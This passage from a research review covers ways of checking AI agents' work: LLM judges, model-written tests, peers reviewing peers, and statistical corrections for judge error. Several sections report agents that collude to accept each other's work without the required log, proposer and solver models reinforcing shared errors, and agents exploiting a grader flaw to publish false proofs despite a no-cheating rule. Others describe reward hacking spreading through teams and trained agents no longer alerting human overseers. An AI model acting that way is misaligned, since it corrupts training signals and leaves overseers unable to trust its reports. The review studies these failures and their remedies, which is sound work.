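Some measurements of self-preference may also be too high. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), a correction to the usual measure reduced Llama-3.3-70B's measured self-preference on mathematics problems from 29.4% to 4.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 46.6% to 18.9%, so the correction did not remove the effect for every model.

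### Evidence the agent did not write

A judge that shares the agent's beliefs can still change its verdict if given a fact that contradicts them. Jin and colleagues tested this with questions about whether a marked area in a medical image lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. Some judges also received a true coordinate from the dataset's human annotations.

| Fact given to the judge | Attempts with a correct verdict |
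|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| A true coordinate that doesn't settle the question | 44% |
| The coordinate that settles it | 57% |

Only the relevant coordinate helped. In the refund example, a judge needs the payment record, and a verified customer name would add nothing. Even when given the deciding fact, judges were right only 57% of the time, which is poor for a question with two possible answers. Some of the failures were unreadable verdicts, but only 60% of the readable verdicts were right. The judges in AJ-Bench likewise made most of their errors after they had found the evidence.

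The researchers also built a method, MirageCheck, that has the same model gather evidence without knowing which answer it is testing. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer.
2. It compares the two answers and writes a neutral question that would decide between them.
3. In a fresh conversation, it answers that question from the image, without seeing either answer.
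4. It decides which answer the recorded evidence supports, without knowing which one was accepted first.

Averaged over the five datasets, this reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40%. The published scores imply that it also reduced the share of right answers accepted, from about 84% to 62%. Used as a reward, it would therefore give far fewer false positives but more than twice as many false negatives. The evidence still depends on the same model's reading of the image, so a misreading can persist through every step.

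### When models write the tests

If the agent's own model wrote a test script, the test may contain the agent's misunderstanding of the task, so it is not an independent check even though it is fixed in advance.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested five models on three sets of programming tasks. Each model wrote ten solutions to each task, and the researchers kept the one faulty solution per task whose fault was hardest to detect. Tests that the models wrote before any code caught about 25% of these faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

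Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected subtle faults. The gap between them is better evidence because it suggests that seeing faulty code leads a model to write tests that accept it. Writing tests from the task description before seeing the code is a simple precaution, though the same model may misread the description both when it writes the tests and when it writes the code.

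Models often write incorrect tests even when they have no faulty code to copy. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) reports that 60% to 73% of model-written tests were correct on average, counting a test as correct if a known correct solution passed it. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), two graduate students examined 100 invalid tests and found that 28% required behaviour that was not part of the task.

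When a test is wrong and the agent hasn't made the same mistake, correct code fails. This weakens the reward, but the errors may average out over many tests. If the agent has made the same mistake, its faulty code passes and training reinforces the misunderstanding. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* argues that wrong tests are tolerable because most tests are right, so correct code still passes more tests than faulty code does. That holds only if faulty code doesn't tend to pass the wrong tests.

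Model-written labels carry a similar risk, though perhaps a smaller one than model-written training answers. In *Preference Leakage*, the score was 23.6% when the large models wrote the answers the student learned from, and 5.2% when they only chose the better of two existing answers.

A model can also check answers against a reference it didn't produce. Jin and colleagues used a language model to label the medical answers as right or wrong, but gave it the reference answers from each dataset and hid the judges' verdicts. An expert agreed with 98 of 100 of its labels. The model only had to decide whether each answer meant the same thing as the reference, so it didn't need to read the image correctly.

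## What peers learn from checking each other repeatedly

Peers that repeatedly check each other's work learn which verdicts earn rewards. They retain this for later tasks in their memory or, if they are in training, in their weights. In several experiments, this made them worse validators.

### A rule that agents can't satisfy

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game to study this problem in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. The researchers behind *PROVE* reused the game and describe it in detail. Two agents play ten episodes together, and each episode has five steps:

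1. Each agent does its own task with tools, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. The software keeps a log of every tool call.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. Each agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other's answer was actually correct, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own answer is right.
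5. Each agent writes a private note about the episode, which stays in its memory.

The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but five messages carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule requires the agents to reject.

Agents usually follow instructions at first, but within a few episodes most pairs start to collude, meaning that both agents accept each other's work without the log. *PROVE*, by Shi, Zhang and Yang, reports collusion in 93.6% of trajectories across ten models. Stronger models did not reliably collude less. On ten of the task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but colluded in 82% of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14%.

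Agents can start breaking the rule without intending to deceive. In one run, an agent followed the rule, received feedback that its verdict was wrong, and eventually wrote in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Of 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. After writing such a note, agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

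### Why accurate feedback discourages checking

*PROVE* derives the cause from the game's points. Suppose the log is missing and the other agent's answer is correct with probability *p*. The expected points from each verdict are:

accept: 10*p*

reject: 10(1 − *p*)

Accepting scores higher whenever *p* is above 1/2. Qwen3.6-27B solved 87% of its tasks, so blind acceptance scored 8.7 points on average and obeying the rule scored 1.3. The feedback came from the correct answers and contained no errors. The agents learned to stop checking because the feedback rewarded correct guesses, and "accept" is usually correct when the peer is competent.

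An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ. The expected rewards are then:

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Rejecting pays more only if the penalty λ exceeds (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

| Chance that the peer is right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
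| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

More competent peers therefore need a larger penalty to keep them honest. The developer would also have to know *p*, which varies between tasks and changes during training. With a very large penalty, rare mistakes would dominate the reward and make training unstable. Peer prediction doesn't easily solve this either, since its guarantees assume that the other participants don't collude.

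### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

*PROVE* leaves the game and its feedback unchanged but trains the agents on a different reward, which depends on whether the log arrived.

| Situation | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better whatever the value of *p*. When the log can be sent, an agent earns more by reading it and judging correctly than by rejecting everything.

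The method also rewards each step according to the outcome it influences. A message receives the average of the two agents' verdict rewards, because it affects what both can verify. A private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict. An agent's tool calls for its own task receive 1 if its answer is correct and −1 otherwise. GRPO then compares each step with the same step in other runs of the same task sequence, so a good rejection receives credit even in a run that otherwise went badly.

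The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after, a difference well within the margin of error.

The trained agents faced the same pressure as before. Because they kept rejecting, they were told 164 times that a rejection was wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. They loosened the rule in their notes in 32% of these cases, down from 78% for the untrained agents. After loosening it, they accepted without the log only 9% of the time, down from 72%.

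The training also worked in settings it hadn't covered. Collusion stayed below 2% when the researchers reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. Its untrained partner still did so in 69%, so a developer can't rely on one careful reviewer to improve the other.

This success depends heavily on external checks. A fixed program decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and requiring at least 99% of them to appear word for word in the messages. Correct answers determine the reward for each agent's own task and, when the log arrives, the rewards for verdicts. After four training updates, task success was 86.7% with the own-task reward and 80.8% without it. *PROVE* therefore shows how to train more reliable peers using labels, but not how peers could replace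 those labels.

Following the rule is also different from judging work well. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the paper's published counts, including counts from a second version of the game in which agents can send the whole log.

| Reviewers | Can the log be sent? | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 71% | 81% |
| Trained | No | 6% | 4% |
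| Untrained | Yes | 97% | 69% |
| Trained | Yes | 92% | 54% |

When the log couldn't be sent, the trained agents rejected nearly everything, as the rule required. Such verdicts would be almost useless as a training reward. When the log could be sent, the agents still accepted 15 of 28 wrong answers, including 7 for which they had received the complete log. The string check confirms only that the evidence arrived, so it can't show whether the reviewer understood it. Both agents also ran on the same model, and models tend to accept the kinds of errors they make themselves.

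The string check makes mistakes too. In this second version, 36.4% of the trained agents' acceptances that it counted as unsupported had in fact followed a complete log, which the other agent had pasted in a slightly different format. The method suits only rules whose evidence a program can confirm without judgment, such as approving code only after its tests pass. The researchers tested it in just one game.

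### When the reward stops or the partner changes

A developer who discovers collusion might remove the incentive or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both remedies in a shorter version of the game, with only code-analysis tasks and two rounds of messages. Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second episode of mutual acceptance, then resumed it several times with one thing changed. Every version starts from the same history, so the results can be compared directly.

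The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log afterwards, with 15 pairs per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
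| All memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all in ten episodes. The agents needed the reward to start colluding, but their memory kept the collusion going.

The penalty result shows that the incentive analysis explains how collusion begins but not why it continues. With a 10-point penalty for every unsupported acceptance, accepting earned 10*p* − 10 and rejecting earned 10(1 − *p*), so rejecting was the better choice unless the peer was always right. Most pairs still kept accepting, but they had only four episodes to adjust, and a longer test might have shown more change.

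Cahyono replaced one member of each pair with a copy that had no memory, which only partly stopped the collusion. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted without the log, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward still running, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes anyway.

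Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomers came from a different model family. A peer from another family may share fewer of the agent's errors, but under the same reward it can still learn that checking isn't worthwhile.

The most reliable remedy was to let the agents send the complete log. When Cahyono did this and planted faults in one agent's work, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, about the same rate as agents with no memory. Similarly, a peer with direct access to the payments database would have no reason to rely on another agent's summary of a refund.

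The collusion was also narrow, at least in a small test with GPT-6-Luna. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, colluding agents never lied to protect their partners, even though telling the truth made the partner lose 10 points. They also rejected almost all work that the partner admitted might be wrong.

These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded within ten episodes. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, collusion almost disappeared once the agents knew that the reward had stopped.

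People who review agents' work may become less strict too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which suggests that the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient towards all code. But the study didn't measure code quality directly, so the agents' code may have deserved the extra approvals.

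### Shared mistakes created by training

Deleting a peer's memory between tasks is a simple precaution when its only job is to supply verdicts, but this can't remove what the peer has learned through changes to its weights. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined that problem in Dr. Zero, a system in which one agent writes questions for another to answer by searching.

The proposer reads a document and writes a question and an answer to it. The solver trains to give the same answer. On later questions, the solver makes five attempts. If *k* of them match the proposer's answer, the proposer earns (5 − *k*)/4, or nothing if none or all match. This rewards questions that look difficult but possible.

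Neither agent sees an outside answer, so one agent's error can spread to the other. If the proposer misreads a document, the solver can learn the mistaken answer, and its later agreement makes the mistake look correct. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, although the agents don't intend to coordinate.

After training ended, GPT-6 Astra checked the saved answers against the source documents. The table shows how often the proposer and solver gave the same wrong answer.

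| Stage or method | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Third round | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Third round, with six extra answers to check each question | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Third round, with CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The extra answers came from the same model and helped only slightly. CrossFit, the researchers' main remedy, divides the documents into two groups and trains a separate solver on each. Each solver then scores only questions from the other group, so it can't repeat a mistake it learned from the same document.

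CrossFit also raised the main solver's average accuracy on seven search benchmarks, from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller model and from 42.8% to 51.2% for the larger one. These benchmarks have reference answers, so the improvement doesn't depend on GPT-6 Astra's judgment.

When a separate solver trained on questions from the same documents, false agreement stayed about as high as in the original system. This supports Jiang's view that a separate validator isn't necessarily independent. But CrossFit's two solvers still began as the same model, so they may share mistakes from before this training.

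### Peer review under a shared outcome

Peers don't always learn to check each other's work less during training. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organisations, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. Every member received the same training signal, based on the organisation's total reward from the task environment. Members earned no reward just for approving each other's work.

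The agents did more peer review as training continued. The share of organisations in which at least one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Reviewing roles grew from 13% to 26% of job titles, and agents wrote and read about three times as much review text per hour.

A plausible explanation for the difference from the collusion game is that approving a colleague's faulty code doesn't help an organisation if the code later fails an external test, while finding the fault might. Zarov and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the study didn't include a comparison group trained on peers' verdicts. It also measured how much reviewing took place, not how often the reviews were right.

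More internal review didn't lead to more reporting to people. In a simulated cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the human evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to 0% at the end. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, agents reported to an inspector in every early run, but from step 100 onward they reported to the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. In a third scenario, about a dangerous product, reporting fell but later recovered.

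Reporting declined, but the agents still refused almost all the harmful actions. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they didn't test this. A developer who relies on peers to find faults in an agent's work should therefore check that the peers also report them.

### When peers notice but can't overturn the verdict

In a Google DeepMind experiment, by contrast, some peers noticed failures that the external check accepted. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, 100 copies of an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. A grading program checked each proof and published the accepted ones in a shared library. The instructions prohibited cheating.

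The agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and others learned of it through the library. Over the next 27 minutes, the grader accepted false solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

| Agents' behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

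The objectors warned others, filed bug reports and proposed repairs. One stopped work in protest. None of this changed a verdict, because the agents had no way to dispute a solution or remove it from the library. They could complain to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints during the run.

The rules also favoured agents that cheated. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem closed permanently once the grader accepted a solution. Honest agents therefore lost the chance to solve problems they were still working on. Some of those that started cheating concluded that the warning against it was a bluff, since they saw no one face consequences.

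Peers were useful here because they could question the standard, while the grader repeated its mistake 34 times. But a majority vote wouldn't have caught the false solutions, because most agents never noticed them. It might be better to let any agent's objection suspend a verdict until a person or a second check reviews it. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, which would create some false alarms.

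The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides broader evidence from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. A single accepted cheat spread through teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when alone. Warnings from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated after a warning if the shared record showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

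Agents don't always copy their peers so readily. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents on a shared message board usually inspected the relevant code or test before acting on another agent's claim. But those runs contained no planted example of a peer's misconduct. Inspection may also offer less protection against a cheat that earns a reward, because an agent that tests it will find that it works.

### When nobody checks the whole

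Peers can also miss a failure because each checks only its own part of the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In each team, a manager divided a software task among eight coders.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

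Teams generally scored lower than single agents, but the gap varied widely. With Claude Mythos Preview, the gap was about 59 percentage points on the sepsis task but only 3 on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A test of one agent is therefore weak evidence of how a team of copies will behave.

The researchers attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer failures. When they did find one, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

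Ordinary peer review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried having dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager review each coder's work, and the coder had to revise its part until the reviewer approved it. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either.

Two other changes worked better together than separately. In one, the manager made a coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

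| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Unlike DeepMind's objectors, the safety lead had the authority to test the whole system and repair a fault in someone else's part. The document didn't increase testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it worked instead by making each coder more cautious.

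Catching more sepsis cases usually meant treating more patients and spending more, so a higher safety score doesn't mean better work overall. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is much weaker on the news task, where the same differences in behaviour accounted for only 16% of the gap, a result that was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the agents' testing and repairs, so they can't be sure those behaviours caused the differences in safety.

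## How much external labelling is needed, and what a verdict costs

Judges and peer agents rarely work without outside information. They may receive a correct answer or a scoring rubric, and developers often use labelled attempts to choose or adjust the judge or agent. Researchers have removed this information to measure how much it contributes.

### Grading without the correct answer

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade one another's answers. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. For 12 of the questions, they graded every answer twice more, first without the detailed criteria and then without either the criteria or the official answer.

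| What the judges received | Agreement between judges | Change in average score | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points | 68% |

Agreement here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, so a value of 1 would mean the judges were interchangeable. The last column covers the five questions whose answers clearly differed in quality.

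The criteria added almost nothing once the judges had the official answer. Without it, the judges became more generous and less able to tell good work from bad. The size of this effect depended on whether they could solve the question themselves. The spread in scores between answers did not shrink much on a mathematics question and one civics question, but it fell to 30–36% of its original size on questions that a judge could only check against the official answer.

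With the full rubric, expensive judges such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same marks as smaller, cheaper models. Differences between judges explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. No person graded the answers, though, so Lin's results measure consistency and not correctness. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) compares automated judgments of agents' work with human labels. An evaluation agent running on the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the human labels on 96.86% of 732 rubric items, while agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol matched 97.27% and 95.49%.

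*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that tests coding agents on code changes the company's engineers have already merged. An agent receives the description of a change and writes its own version, which GPT-5.5 scores against the engineers' version. The researchers also regraded four models' work on about 50 tasks with less evidence, removing the engineers' version.

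| What the grader saw | Share of work accepted, by model |
|---|---|
| The agent's code and the engineers' code | 64% to 73% |
| The agent's code and the task description | 90% to 100% |
| The agent's own report, without any code | 90% to 96% |

Pass/fail verdicts from the last two graders would make poor rewards. If a grader accepts 98% of attempts, all eight attempts in a GRPO group pass about 85% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. The graders' scores from 0 to 100 still put the four models in the expected order. But training requires ranking eight attempts at one task, which is harder than comparing models by their averages over 50 tasks.

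Part of the gap may come from errors in the full grader's verdicts, which served as the reference. Engineers reviewed 58 of them and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts rejected code for omitting details that were in the engineers' version but not in the task description. So some of the extra work that the other graders accepted may have been good.

### Ten labelled examples

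A validator may not need a reference for every task if a few labelled examples can keep it reliable. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system that builds its own scoring metric from small detectors, each looking for one kind of fault. The system favours combinations of detectors that agree with ten labelled examples, and the researchers audit the resulting metric on further examples withheld from the system. The metric then guides changes to an agent's skills.

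On programming, database queries and report writing, the agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did when correct answers or the best available rubric guided the same process. Without the safeguards that tied it to the labelled examples, the metric collapsed into a "vacuous detector" that could not tell good work from bad.

Ten labelled examples didn't prevent reward hacking. When the agent wrote reports, its skills evolved to exploit the rubric. A separate judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. The labels made the metric usable, but the system still needed a second check that wasn't used in the optimisation.

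### What a small labelled sample buys

Developers can also use a labelled sample to estimate a judge's error rates and correct its overall acceptance rate. The method dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that a judge accepts some successes and some failures:

accepted share = true success rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true success rate) × false positive rate

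Rearranging gives:

true success rate = (accepted share − false positive rate)/(1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of attempts, with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%. The true success rate is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.1), or about 57%. In 100 attempts, the judge would accept about 51 of the 57 successes and 9 of the 43 failures.

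However, the error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give an approximate formula for its size in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. The table applies their formula to a judge that accepts 600 of 1,000 attempts, assuming that half the labelled attempts are successes.

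| Source of the error rates | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 53% to 61% |
| 1,000 labelled attempts | 52% to 62% |
| 100 labelled attempts | 47% to 68% |
| 20 labelled attempts | 35% to 79% |

Running the judge on more attempts can't make up for a shortage of labels. With 100 labels, even an unlimited number of judgments would only narrow the range to 48–67%.

Weak judges increase the uncertainty because the formula divides by a smaller number. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 30%, 100 labels would leave a range of 24% to 90%. Comparing two systems is harder still because both estimates are uncertain. In one example from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labelled cases per condition, the corrected difference between two conditions could lie between −14.6 and +19.7 percentage points.

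A developer might do better to ignore the judge. If people labelled 100 randomly chosen attempts and found that 57 had succeeded, the range for the success rate would be 47% to 67%, slightly narrower than the one from 100 labels and 1,000 judgments.

Choi and colleagues tested how often this happens by having eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even with free and unlimited judgments, the correction needed fewer human labels than direct labelling in only 6 of 56 pairings. On questions with images, it never did. The largest saving, about 31% of the labels, would come from having GPT-5.5 judge the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the correction would have needed four times as many labels as direct labelling.

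This result applies to one way of combining labels with judgments. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another, called PPI++. It starts with the success rate among the labelled attempts, then adjusts it according to whether the judge accepted more or fewer of the remaining attempts:

estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the other attempts − its acceptance rate on the labelled ones)

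The developer chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example with 100 labels and 1,000 further judgments, the best λ is about 0.65 and the range shrinks to 50–64%, which is as precise as labelling about 180 attempts directly. The method needs a random sample of the current agent's own attempts. The older correction can reuse error rates from another agent, but only if the judge errs equally often on both agents' attempts, which is doubtful when judges favour related models.

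A judge is still useful in training even when using it for measurement saves few labels. GRPO needs a verdict on every attempt, and labelling 100 of 1,000 attempts leaves the other 900 without one.

Labels can also show developers how to improve a judge. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, an early revision made the mathematical proof grader stricter. A later revision aligned it with human grades, and Iacob and colleagues report that it then gave credit to proofs that used a different method from the reference solution.

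### Correcting the reward for the judge's errors

The same arithmetic can adjust each reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained an agent to operate macOS, Windows and Linux. A small vision model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task.

The researchers didn't use human labels as rewards, but they did need them to measure the judge. They set aside 2,520 of their 7,560 tasks for this, labelled the outcomes and estimated separate error rates for each operating system. They then replaced the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, with:

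corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate)/(1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

If the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. A success is accepted 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, which is 1. A failure is accepted 20% of the time and its average reward is 0, so the judge's errors cancel out on average.

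The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed on three public benchmarks.

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One shared model, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One shared model, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

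Training on raw verdicts already helped in every case, which is good evidence that a noisy judge can improve an agent. The correction added an average of 1.6 points for the shared model and 5.1 for the separate models.

Whether the correction caused these extra gains is less clear. It multiplies every reward by the same factor and adds the same constant, so it doesn't change which attempts score higher. GRPO would cancel it, because subtracting the group's average removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor.

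Sumyk and Kosovan used a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each result with a learned prediction. They acknowledge that, in expectation, this kind of change has no effect on such methods either, though it can affect training in practice. In the shared model, the three operating systems had different error rates, so the correction at least changed their relative weight. But the larger gain came from the separate models, where the correction changed every reward in the same way. The results have no error bars, so the gain could reflect the scale of the rewards, chance or both.

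The correction also doesn't distinguish genuine successes from false ones. An agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund receives 1.14 if the judge accepts the claim, the same as an honest agent.

### Why fixed error rates go out of date

Sumyk and Kosovan measured the judge's error rates on a fixed set of labelled attempts and warn that the rates may change as the agent learns. Suppose the false positive rate rises from 20% to 50% during training, while the judge still accepts 60% of attempts. A developer using the old rates would still calculate a success rate of 57%, but the true rate would be (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.1), or 25%. The average corrected reward for a failed attempt would rise from 0 to 0.43.

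Shifts of this size occurred in Wang's experiment with mathematics judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of validators' errors and cites one in which a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from the strongest.

Gupta and Joshi's survey also shows how much more harm patterned errors do than random ones. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the mathematics questions, and the trained model scored 72%, compared with 76% for a model trained on clean rewards. In another, the validator accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Developers can't tell random errors from patterned ones by the false positive rate alone, so they need to label recent attempts and look at what the accepted failures have in common.

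### Changing only the validator

The most direct way to compare validators is to keep the agent and its budget the same and change only the source of the verdict. Few studies do this with agents that use tools.

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wan, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web. They rewarded one version according to how many words its answer shared with the correct one, and the other according to whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged that its answer agreed with the correct one. Over three runs of each, the version judged by Gemini performed substantially better.

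Word overlap is a crude rule because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the correct one and earn nearly full reward. "The shop refunded $45 on 3 May" could do so if the refund was actually $40. Both versions used the same correct answers, so the comparison shows that a model can apply a label better than a poor rule can, not that judges are better than labels. A related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the final test, but it too had the correct answers, and the researchers found that it agreed closely with their own reading of 100 cases.

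In one comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained on mathematics with a rule-based checker lost some accuracy because the checker rejected correct answers in unexpected formats. With a fine-tuned judge instead, the reward stopped tracking true accuracy at about step 450, and the model got worse while its reward rose. Judge quality also mattered. In another comparison, a coding model trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.704, while one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871.

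Correct answers beat every judge in Wang's experiment, while a peer's vote roughly matched them in Co-RL, but neither experiment used agents with tools.

In the closest comparison for agents, *Verify by Doing*, Lin and colleagues ran an existing search method, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, in two ways. One version revised the agent's instructions using benchmark scores, and the other used only what it could observe in the environment. Both made six attempts at each task with the same model.

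| Feedback for the same search method | Workflows | Banking | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 31.8% | 41.2% | 78.0% |
| Benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

External scores raised performance by 5.6 to 15.2 percentage points. Without them, the evolving Evaluator in Verify by Doing recovered about half of this gain on workflows and banking and nearly four-fifths on documents.

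The gap probably overstates the value of external feedback. The version with benchmark scores also used them to choose its final answer, and the same scores then graded that answer. It could therefore pick any successful attempt among the six. The model's weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn from each kind of feedback. No published study appears to train the same tool-using agent, on the same budget, with a final-state check, a learned judge and a peer agent in turn.

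### What each kind of verdict costs

An external check is expensive to build but cheap to run, while a human label costs about the same every time. A judge is cheap to run on each attempt, but developers need labels to measure its errors. They also need labels to measure a peer agent's errors, and a peer agent uses more computation than a judge because it opens files or makes several calls before deciding.

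| Validator | Before training | For each attempt | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| External check | Build the environment and specify each outcome | Very little | AppWorld took 14 months |
| Human label | Write instructions and train reviewers | A person's time | Three experts spent 86.5 hours on the work of three coding systems |
| Learned judge | Write a prompt or train a model, and label a sample | One or more model calls | A few cents per transcript |
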